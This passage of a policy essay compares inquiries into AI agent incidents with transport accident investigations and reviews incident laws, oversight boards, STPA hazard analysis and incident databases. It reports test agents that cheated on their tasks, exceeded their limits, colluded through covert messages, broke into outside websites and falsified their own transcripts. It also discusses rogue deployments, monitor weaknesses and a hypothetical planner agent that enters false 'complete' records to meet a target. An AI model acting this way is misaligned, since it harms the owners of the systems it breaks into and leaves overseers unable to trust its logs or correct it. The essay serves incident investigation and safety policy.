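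| Factor | Agents at OpenAI | Mythos 5 at the British institute |
|---|---|---|
| System | A very persistent research model; agents trained to collaborate in some cases | Safety filters off; training that may reward finishing a task at any cost |
| Context | Impossible tasks; tens of thousands of agents started together, some with budgets for many days | Open internet; a summary that called real people personas |
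| Cognitive error | Belief that the scoring system would read transcripts | Treating a real programmer as part of the exercise |

The scheme helps show what an inquiry has left out. METR had plenty of evidence for the second and third rows, but for the first it had little more than one researcher's remark and a description that OpenAI had partly redacted. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the agent's tools, and to give investigators access to them, as OpenAI did with the logs.

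The third row is harder to use. An agent that misreads a request has made an error, but the agents at OpenAI recognised that the attack was outside their task and still joined it. HFACS, the coding scheme for human factors, separates errors from violations for this reason. A scheme for agents needs the same distinction, but coders would probably disagree about it even more than they do for pilots, because replays often don't show which of the two occurred.

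### Beside a transport inquiry

| | NTSB, major airline crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Järviniemi and colleagues at the British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law, with subpoenas | OpenAI's consent | Its own test; model access from the companies |
| Who set the scope | The investigators | OpenAI and the investigators | The institute |
| People | About eight specialist groups | Three AI researchers | Six authors, on the model's behaviour |
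| Time | 12 to 24 months | Six days on site | About three months |
| Main record | Recorders, wreckage, interviews | Transcripts and messages, some altered | Full transcripts with the models' reasoning |
| Can they repeat the event? | Parts of it, in a simulator or laboratory | Not with the main model | Yes, in simulation |
| Control of the text | The board | OpenAI could redact | The institute |

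Investigators of AI agent incidents could read the agents' reasoning as it developed, an advantage that aviation investigators at the NTSB and France's BEA lack. The BEA, for example, had to infer what the pilots of Air France Flight 447 were thinking. The agents' reasoning may be incomplete or self-serving, but witness statements can be too.

The inquiries involved a much narrower range of people, and neither inquiry in the table had anything like an operations or human-performance group. At OpenAI, such a group would have asked who decided to start tens of thousands of agents at once, who was supposed to watch them, what that person's screen showed, and why the agents could go on exchanging messages for days. Investigating these questions doesn't require access to a secret model. A psychologist and someone who has run a control room could have begun interviews on the first morning, if the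 agreement had allowed it.

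## Rules and proposals for investigating AI incidents

Nobody could have held those interviews without OpenAI's permission, because no government safety investigator is responsible for examining AI accidents. As late as March 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found no concerted American effort even to collect reports of such accidents. Since then, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares what these laws cover.

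Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report any "serious incident", which means a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. They don't have to report near misses. The deadline is 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone died and 15 days otherwise. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then. A separate article already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

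California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It makes large AI developers report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
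3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident. An earlier version of the act would have covered only incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour reporting deadline. The act takes effect in January 2027.

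### Why California didn't count the Hugging Face breach

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency services office, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The remaining ground was deception, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

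The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. METR did not report the agents' falsified records until 16 days after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about them. Even so, the state would have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which would have been hard because the forgeries were so crude.

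The legislature had narrowed the law. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants a stronger SB 53.

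Another weakness of a rule like California's is that the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that watches its agents poorly gets more time to report. In June OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency, and OpenAI learned of it in August. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the company told his government only on 10 September, by writing to a general email inbox. Companies also can't rely on automatic monitoring alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

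### A report is not an investigation

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from NIST, the US agency for technical standards, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. In aviation, such a notification starts an investigation. In California, the process can end with the notification, because SB 53 doesn't require anybody to investigate. The state doesn't have to publish the report either.

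California's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach to look for violations, and in November the state sued OpenAI. These actions may establish who is liable, but they also give OpenAI's engineers good reason to speak only through lawyers.

Under Article 73, the company investigates itself. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes, which protects evidence. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. A company could therefore comply fully without any outsider reading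 the transcripts.

### The federal position

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Days later, according to Hoefer, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches and other incidents. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

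On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is affected. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and look for the cause elsewhere. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

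The Hugging Face breach was plainly an incident by this definition, but not under California's law. The agencies ask companies to grade incidents by severity, keep and analyse evidence, strengthen their controls before restarting the agents, and notify the government. They also want logs that are hard to tamper with, which is sensible after the forgeries at OpenAI.

The practices are voluntary, so companies can ignore them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as subjects for future work.

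Members of Congress have proposed going further. In July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced a bill that would make AI companies report incidents and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In September Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. In November, after a series of technology outages, a bipartisan group proposed a cyber and AI review board, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

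### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for ordinary computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its first 15 members were senior federal officials and experts from companies such as Google, and all of them had other jobs.

The board published three reports. The first, in 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software built into many other programs. The board warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or more. The second report, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had used simple methods to break into well-defended companies. The board was supposed to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into several federal agencies, but it never published a review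 of that hack.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's third report, in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised the company for leaving a mistaken public explanation of the intrusion uncorrected for months. The board's deputy chair, who worked for Google, a Microsoft competitor, stood aside from the review.

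The board managed this without subpoena power because Microsoft cooperated. Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government, which gave it a strong reason to help. A company with less to lose could have declined. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress for limited subpoena power in 2023 but didn't get it.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board never finished its investigation into how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone companies.

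| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Act of Congress |
| Members | Five, full-time | 15 at first, part-time | Five |
| Protection from dismissal | Five-year terms | None in practice | Five-year terms |
| Subpoenas | Yes | No | Yes |

Markey's bill would correct the obvious faults. The Senate would confirm the board's members, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could examine near misses and would not assign legal fault. But its main task would be to investigate hacks led by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The break-in at the Australian portal might fall outside that task, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police would fall outside it because it was not a hack.

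### Two sets of proposals

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, made seven recommendations in its September 2026 brief. The incidents of that year show why each might help.

| GovAI's recommendation | Gap it would address |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Article 73 covers only actual harm |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's agents were taking a test |
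| Require independent investigation of serious cases | METR needed OpenAI's consent |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test |
| Specify which data companies must keep | METR's transcripts gave no times for individual actions |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A candid report can help someone sue the company |
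| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Other developers may repeat the same mistake |

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends one, because developers are reluctant to disclose anything that increases their legal risk. The Danish air traffic controllers and NASA's reporting scheme suggest that such protection works for individuals. But a company might report a serious failure mainly to gain immunity, so GovAI is right to suggest a trial first. Congress could also copy the aviation rule that protects what a person tells investigators but not the underlying facts, so that a victim could still use the company's logs.

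The agency that receives the reports matters too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and counts the choice between a regulator and an agency without regulatory powers as an important design decision. Pilots were slow to report their own mistakes to the FAA, and AI companies may be just as slow to report incidents to an agency that can shut down their models, a power Lieu and Moran's bill would grant.

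Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI focus more on what happens after the report. Their proposed federal body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it would investigate only when a clear trigger applied and would limit the investigation to that incident. As quoted by Common Dreams, the law would protect certain confidential information and give one agency priority, so that several didn't investigate the same event.

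How useful this body is will depend on what triggers its investigations. If Congress requires a death or injury, it will repeat California's mistake. Unauthorised entry into someone else's systems would be a better trigger. It would have covered both the Hugging Face and Australian portal incidents, and an investigator can usually establish it in a few days.

Limiting an inquiry to the incident itself is riskier, because a company could use a strict legal limit to withhold its training records. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded such records. The NTSB also investigates what happened before the day of a crash, and an AI investigator should likewise be able to decide how far back to look.

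### Objections

AI companies have valuable secrets, including how they train their models, and would not want a rival to read about them in a public report. The NTSB has the same problem with aircraft manufacturers. It can read their trade secrets and, where safety requires it, publish them after giving the company a chance to object. The NTSB, not the company, makes the final decision about what to publish, which is an important difference from METR's inquiry. A harder problem is that a board with thousands of transcripts of successful hacks would be an attractive target for spies. It might do better to read the most sensitive records at the company's offices, as METR did, but with the legal power to stay until it had finished.

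A safety inquiry could also interfere with a criminal one. The NTSB gives way to the police or the FBI if an accident was a crime. That is rare in aviation, but a break-in by AI agents looks like a crime from the start. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face the same way, it would probably have been a criminal violation of US computer law. If Congress copied the NTSB's rule, the FBI might end up with almost every case, and witnesses would stop talking.

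Congress could instead let safety investigators lead unless they find that a person directed the agents. The federal definition already makes this distinction. Investigators often won't know on the first day whether a person did, but they and the FBI can each work from an identical copy of a transcript, which they couldn't do with an engine that has to be taken apart.

Involving intelligence agencies raises a similar difficulty. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a legally mandated system to counter threats to national security. An agency with that purpose would have good reasons to keep its findings secret, which would prevent other developers from learning from them. Reporting to a security agency may be worthwhile, but it can't replace a published investigation.

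Few people can do this work. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics already complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. A new board would compete for the same researchers with companies that can pay far more, but Britain's AI Security Institute has hired people who can run difficult replays, so a government can recruit them. Markey's bill calls for engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. A board would also need specialists in human performance and management, who are easier to find.

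A board could also become political. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in December 2026 House Democrats were planning to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. Fixed terms and the limit of three members per party would help. But President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman before his term ended, so a statute gives only partial protection, and a board that depends on an executive order has even less. Without a board, though, the main public investigators would be congressional committees and attorneys general, who are also politicians.

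There may also be more incidents than any board could investigate. Researchers at AI companies have said that hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened in the summer of 2026. The NTSB doesn't send a team to every light-aircraft accident. An AI board could similarly investigate perhaps five incidents a year in depth and collect short standard reports on the rest, as Finland does for road crashes. It would first have to decide how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs in many deployments of one model is one incident or many, and the answer could change the national total a hundredfold.

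The variety of incidents is harder to deal with. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, is modeled on aviation but acknowledges that AI differs from it in important ways. A board might have to investigate a hacked software company one month and a mistaken medical diagnosis the next. The Dutch Safety Board covers a similar range by assembling a new team for each case, but loses some depth. An American board could leave medical devices and cars to the agencies that already understand them and begin with AI agents that break into other people's systems. Those cases resemble one another, and no other safety investigator is responsible for them.

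## Forecasting how AI deployments will fail

A board that had investigated a dozen break-ins by AI agents would know those cases well, but a railway company about to let AI agents plan its track repairs needs to know what will go wrong on its own railway. Its managers may want a forecast of which failure modes are possible, how likely each one is, or when one will occur.

Investigation practice is most useful for finding possible failure modes. Someone who has established why a barrier failed in one place can look for the same arrangement elsewhere. At Reagan National, controllers who knew about near misses proposed adding a warning to the helicopter chart at the spot where a collision later occurred.

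To estimate how likely a failure is, an analyst also needs to know how often the same situation ended harmlessly, and the situation has to stay much the same while she counts the outcomes. Few AI deployments meet either condition yet. Investigations are almost no help in predicting when something will happen. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2026) puts the chance that AI companies will have automated their whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. An estimate like this depends on trends in what models can do, and nobody could have derived it from accident reports.

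### STPA step by step

STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the counterpart of CAST for systems that haven't failed yet. The analyst works through five steps:

1. List the losses that people want to prevent, such as deaths or a wrecked train.
2. List the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. A hazard in STPA has to be something the designers can control. Fog doesn't count, but a train going too fast for the fog does.
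3. Draw the control structure, as in CAST.
4. Find the unsafe control actions. For every instruction, ask whether it could cause a hazard if a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late.
5. Write scenarios that explain why a controller might do this, or why a correct instruction might have no effect.

The fourth step is tedious, but it distinguishes STPA from an ordinary discussion of what could go wrong by making the analyst ask about instructions that everybody considers harmless.

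### Agents that plan track repairs

A hypothetical railway has twelve districts. In each district an AI agent, the planner, reads the track crews' reports, decides which inspections and repairs come next, and books times when signallers close the line for the crews to work. All the planners write to one job register. A second AI model, the checker, reads each plan or entry and approves it or sends it back. A human maintenance manager sees a daily summary and anything the checker has sent back twice.

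The losses to prevent are injuries to crews and passengers. The two main hazards are a crew being on a line that is open to trains and trains running over points with a dangerous defect.

| Controller | Instructions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance manager | Rules and targets for the planners | Daily summary, plans returned twice |
| Planner | Jobs, line closures, "complete" entries | Crew reports, job register |
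| Checker | Approval or return | The plan, the planner's explanation, the register |
| Signaller | Closing and reopening the line | Approved closure times, calls from crews |
| Track crew | Adjustments and repairs | Measurements of the track |

The table already shows a problem. Everything the checker sees comes from the planner or from a register that the planners write.

The first unsafe control action is that a planner marks an inspection as complete when nobody has measured the points. Suppose a crew runs out of daylight and reports "points attended, gap to be confirmed". The planner may misread this as meaning the inspection is finished. Or it may interpret the report correctly and mark the job complete anyway, because the manager has told it to keep overdue inspections below 2%. A clearer report form would help with the misreading, but the railway can prevent deliberate false entries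 only by making them impossible, for example by having the crew's measuring instrument send its readings straight to a part of the register that planners can't edit.

**A line reopened too soon.** The other unsafe action is for a planner to end a line closure while a crew is still on the track. If a repair overruns, the crew telephones the signaller, but the register still shows the planned finishing time. The closure then seems unneeded, so the planner cancels it. A signaller who remembers the call will refuse to reopen the line, but one who has just come on duty may not know about it. The remedy is a rule that only the crew can declare the line clear, by speaking directly to the signaller.

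A false "complete" entry can also mislead other planners. The planner in the next district routes a weekend diversion over the unmeasured points because the register shows a recent inspection. A third planner sees the extra traffic, finds that two plans now rely on those points, and postpones a repair there. Each later planner acts reasonably on the information it has, but each new plan makes the false entry look better confirmed. The railway can limit this by labelling every entry as either a crew's measurement or an agent's inference, and forbidding planners to rely on another agent's inference.

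When the planner and the checker run on the same model, the checker's approval is least reliable for the reports that confuse the planner. A model that takes "attended" to mean "inspected" in one role will probably do so in the other. A checker from another company should help, though probably less than the manager hopes, because AI developers train their models on much of the same text. A short conventional program that checks for a measurement behind every "complete" entry would help more, since it doesn't have to interpret English.

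One warning sign is a "complete" entry that both models accepted without a measurement. The program can count these, and the manager should also record the total number of entries. Another warning sign is a planner that resubmits a rejected plan with the same facts and a more persuasive explanation. An agent that had misunderstood the problem would usually change the plan.

If something does go wrong, investigators will need:

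- the exact version of each model and its instructions
- everything each agent received, including the register as it was at that moment
- each agent's written reasoning, actions and results, with times
- what the checker saw and answered
- what the manager's screen showed
- saved points from which to run replays.

The railway should store all this where the agents can't change it. It should also make the AI provider promise to keep the old model available, because the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model behind most of the incident.

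The false inspection record in this example comes from Grayrigg. Accident reports help analysts make forecasts by giving them questions to ask about systems that nobody has built yet.

### Putting numbers on the example

To estimate probabilities, which STPA doesn't produce, engineers often use a **fault tree**, which starts from one unwanted event and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, allowing for any connection between them, and roughly adds the probabilities of events that would each be enough alone.

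Take as the unwanted event that dangerously defective points go unmeasured while the register shows them as inspected. With invented figures, and leaving out the simple program, the calculation goes like this:

1. The railway schedules 12,000 inspections a year, and 1 report in 100 is ambiguous, which makes 120.
2. The planner misreads 1 in 10 of those, so it makes 12 false entries a year.
3. One set of points in 200 has a dangerous defect.
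4. If the checker catches 99% of the false entries, the event happens about once in 1,700 years.
5. If the checker shares half of the planner's misreadings, it happens about once in 33 years.

Changing one assumption about the checker changes the answer fiftyfold. The calculation is useful even though its figures are invented, because the manager can test that assumption in an afternoon by giving the checker several hundred ambiguous reports with known answers.

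The deliberate false entry is much harder to include, because an annual average would hide changes in how often it happens. Misreadings are probably spread over the year, but an agent that cheats to meet a target may do it rarely for months and then constantly in the week when the target becomes hard to reach.

Researchers have begun to apply such methods to AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) reanalysed a published argument that an AI agent working inside an AI company would not leak the company's data, and found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose using STPA to derive rules that software can enforce, such as limits on where an agent may send confidential data. Software could also enforce the rule that planners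 can't edit measurements.

**Probabilistic risk assessment** combines many such failure sequences into an estimate for a whole installation, as the NRC's models do for nuclear power stations. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), offers a procedure and a workbook for tracing paths from an AI system's abilities to harm in society. Nuclear analysts can look up how often diesel generators fail to start, but AI analysts mostly have to rely on judgement. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues used nine models of cyberattacks to combine estimates from human experts and from language models imitating experts. They concluded that AI makes attackers faster and more successful. They studied people misusing AI, so their figures don't apply to agents that act against instructions.

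None of these four works checks its forecasts against later incidents. They show that people can carry out the analysis, but it isn't yet known whether railways or AI companies that do so have fewer failures.

### What incident collections can and can't show

An analyst who wants real figures will probably turn to a collection of past incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, and adds new ones as it finds them. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five its deception could have fooled the user even on closer review.

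Of the 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own tests. Its staff quickly reviewed a larger set, which included more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and chose the incidents they found most interesting. Companies shared two more anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, including 21 from reports Anthropic published about its own models. Anthropic's models may misbehave more than others, or the company may publish more. Tesla's share of reported crashes is hard to interpret for the same reason.

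The severity grades have a similar weakness because METR had Claude Opus 4.7 score the incidents within each category, and Opus 4.7 is the subject of seven of those incidents.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 487 records after merging duplicates among 602 candidates. In 336 of these, an agent built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of the 336 (24%) involved real harm. The registry's full figures show why this does not mean that an agent failure has a one-in-four chance of hurting somebody.

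| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The share of records that involve harm depends mainly on how many records of each type the registry contains. If researchers published another 336 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall from 24% to 12% without agents becoming any safer. Kumar and colleagues say that the figure describes their collection, not the risk of using an agent. The share rose to 40% when they left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records.

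Selective reporting can greatly distort the share of failures that appear harmful. Suppose agents fail 10,000 times and 100 of those failures do harm. If half of the harmful failures and 1 in 200 of the 9,900 harmless ones reach the news and enter a database, it will contain about 50 of each. About half of the records will involve harm, although the true share is 1%. An analyst could correct for this if she knew both reporting rates, but nobody knows them.

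The AI Incident Database accepts public reports of alleged harm or near harm. It also ranks its most frequent contributors, so its total can rise because they submit more reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database offers several ways of classifying incidents, but nobody has applied any of them to all its records. Counts are also uncertain because one entry can cover more than one incident. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, combines separate incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

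Most cases never reach a public collection. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September 2026 that leading AI companies were examining tens of thousands of episodes. METR's 44 and the registry's 487 are very small samples by comparison, and neither was drawn at random.

A company can do better with its own records, because it knows how many runs went well. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But many of those runs probably had no open internet connection, so their agents could not have reached anyone's systems. The rate among runs with a connection would be more useful, just as the close encounters at Reagan mattered more than all the landings.

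The collections are much better at showing what can happen. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent security tests, in all of which an attacker tries to trick the agent. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker. In one of them, in July 2025, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A railway that used only InjecAgent would never test for the false "complete", because that failure involves no attacker.

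### What people predicted before July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face can be used to test how well such failures were foreseen, because several organisations had published warnings before it. In January 2025, METR published a post arguing that AI models can be dangerous before their public release, and most of the agents in the incident ran on an unreleased model. IST held two exercises in April and June 2025 about losing control of an AI at a leading company, and concluded that monitoring was well behind what models could do.

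METR gave the most specific warning, two months before the incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it study their internal models from mid-February to mid-March, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusions. Agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". It had also found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their limits when a task was hard.

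This was a good forecast of the failure mode. In July, agents given very hard or impossible tasks cheated, worked together without permission and tried to disguise what they had done. It can't be scored as a forecast of likelihood because METR gave no probability.

Forecasts of ability also did well. Meserole (2026), who heads an industry body for AI developers, told a House subcommittee in June that Anthropic's newest model had scored 93% on one benchmark, only slightly above the level projected for that date. But forecasts of a model's abilities are little help in predicting what it will do with them.

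OpenAI also had warnings. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* refers to media reports that someone had warned the company that its training approach could lead to such incidents. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents in separate tests had been leaving one another messages since May. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked how OpenAI had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks. These messages were precursors in the strict sense, because the July attack depended on the same kind of cooperation. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" (CNAS, 2026).

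Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, later wrote that she had been wrong about five things before she saw the evidence. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that the test had been set up for several agents. She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and she had expected the agents to be looking for the answers to their tasks. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to try so hard to manipulate their records.

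Cotra was about as well informed as an outsider could be, so the list is a fair measure of what experts had missed. They expected agents to cheat and escape, but not that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would organise themselves, which tests of one agent at a time could not have shown. An analyst using STPA might have missed this too, because she draws the channels between controllers that she knows about, and OpenAI had intended these agents to have none. To find one, she would have had to ask what else two agents could both read and write.

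Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he called for companies to disclose more about their models' abilities and about incidents, to help anticipate future ones. Senator Andy Kim worried at the same hearing that many incidents never become public.

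More disclosure would reveal more failure modes. Estimating their rates would also require companies to publish how many runs they had searched and how. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) quotes Painter as saying that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious goal of cheating on their tests. An analyst who searched only for earlier hacks would have missed the best precursor, cheating, of which METR had more than 100 examples from its own evaluations.

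After the summer, it was easy to predict that agents under test would again act against real websites, and in October they did. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The agents did not reach any private data.

Nobody has a comparable record of getting dates right. In late August Cotra thought that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. That period ends in February 2027, and people may still disagree then about whether the agents could do it. In September Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. The railway could make more modest forecasts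 that it can score, such as a 20% chance of at least one unmeasured "complete" in the next 1,000 inspections. After a year, the manager would know how far to trust the forecasters.

### Where the comparison with transport fails

The main objection to using past incidents is that AI models change within months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and the report expects pricing models built this way always to be out of date. The newest AI models are also becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. As with Waymo's robotaxis, the software under investigation may be out of use before investigators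 publish their report.

The change can also make a barrier look stronger than it is. According to IST, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same obstacle in its test environment and given up. Staff who saw this could have concluded that the barrier worked, when it had stopped only models that lacked the skill or persistence to get past it.

Models change faster than the arrangements around them. IST found that in all the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet. A new model doesn't change any of these conditions. Findings about who can edit a register or reopen a line should therefore stay accurate for years, while a measured error rate may be out of date after the next update.

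Another difference is that copies of a model fail alike. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments use models from three providers, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. Transport has a milder form of this problem. Every 737 MAX had the same software, but pilots vary in experience and judgement, and some will notice what others miss. The railway loses most of that variety by running twelve planners on one model. However, a weakness found in one planner is probably present in all twelve, and one correction can reach them all.

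The difference that troubles forecasters most is that agents, unlike an aeroplane's angle-of-attack sensor, may behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. People do this too. A pilot flies more carefully with an examiner in the cockpit, so accident investigators have never been able to treat good behaviour under observation as proof of good behaviour at other times. The effect may be larger with agents, and it can also affect the evidence investigators rely on. METR notes that none of its 44 incidents involved an agent effectively erasing evidence or disabling monitors, but in July some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts.

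For this reason METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems. That month METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The railway can't assume that a log showing no problems means its planners are behaving well unless it has tried to deceive its own monitor and failed.

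AI agents also do not form a stable fleet that can be counted. A year of A330 flights is a reasonable unit because the aeroplanes and their tasks are much alike. A year of agent use could include one agent that books meetings and another that runs a power station, both on the same model, and a new instruction can change either agent's behaviour overnight. An analyst can still count within one deployment, as the railway would with its inspections, but it is doubtful that the result would apply to another railway that gives its planners different tools.

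Two advantages partly make up for these problems. Agents leave transcripts of ordinary work too, so an analyst can study thousands of uneventful decisions as closely as a failure. Replays also take few resources, so she doesn't have to wait for incidents. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use such performance tests in place of missing loss data.

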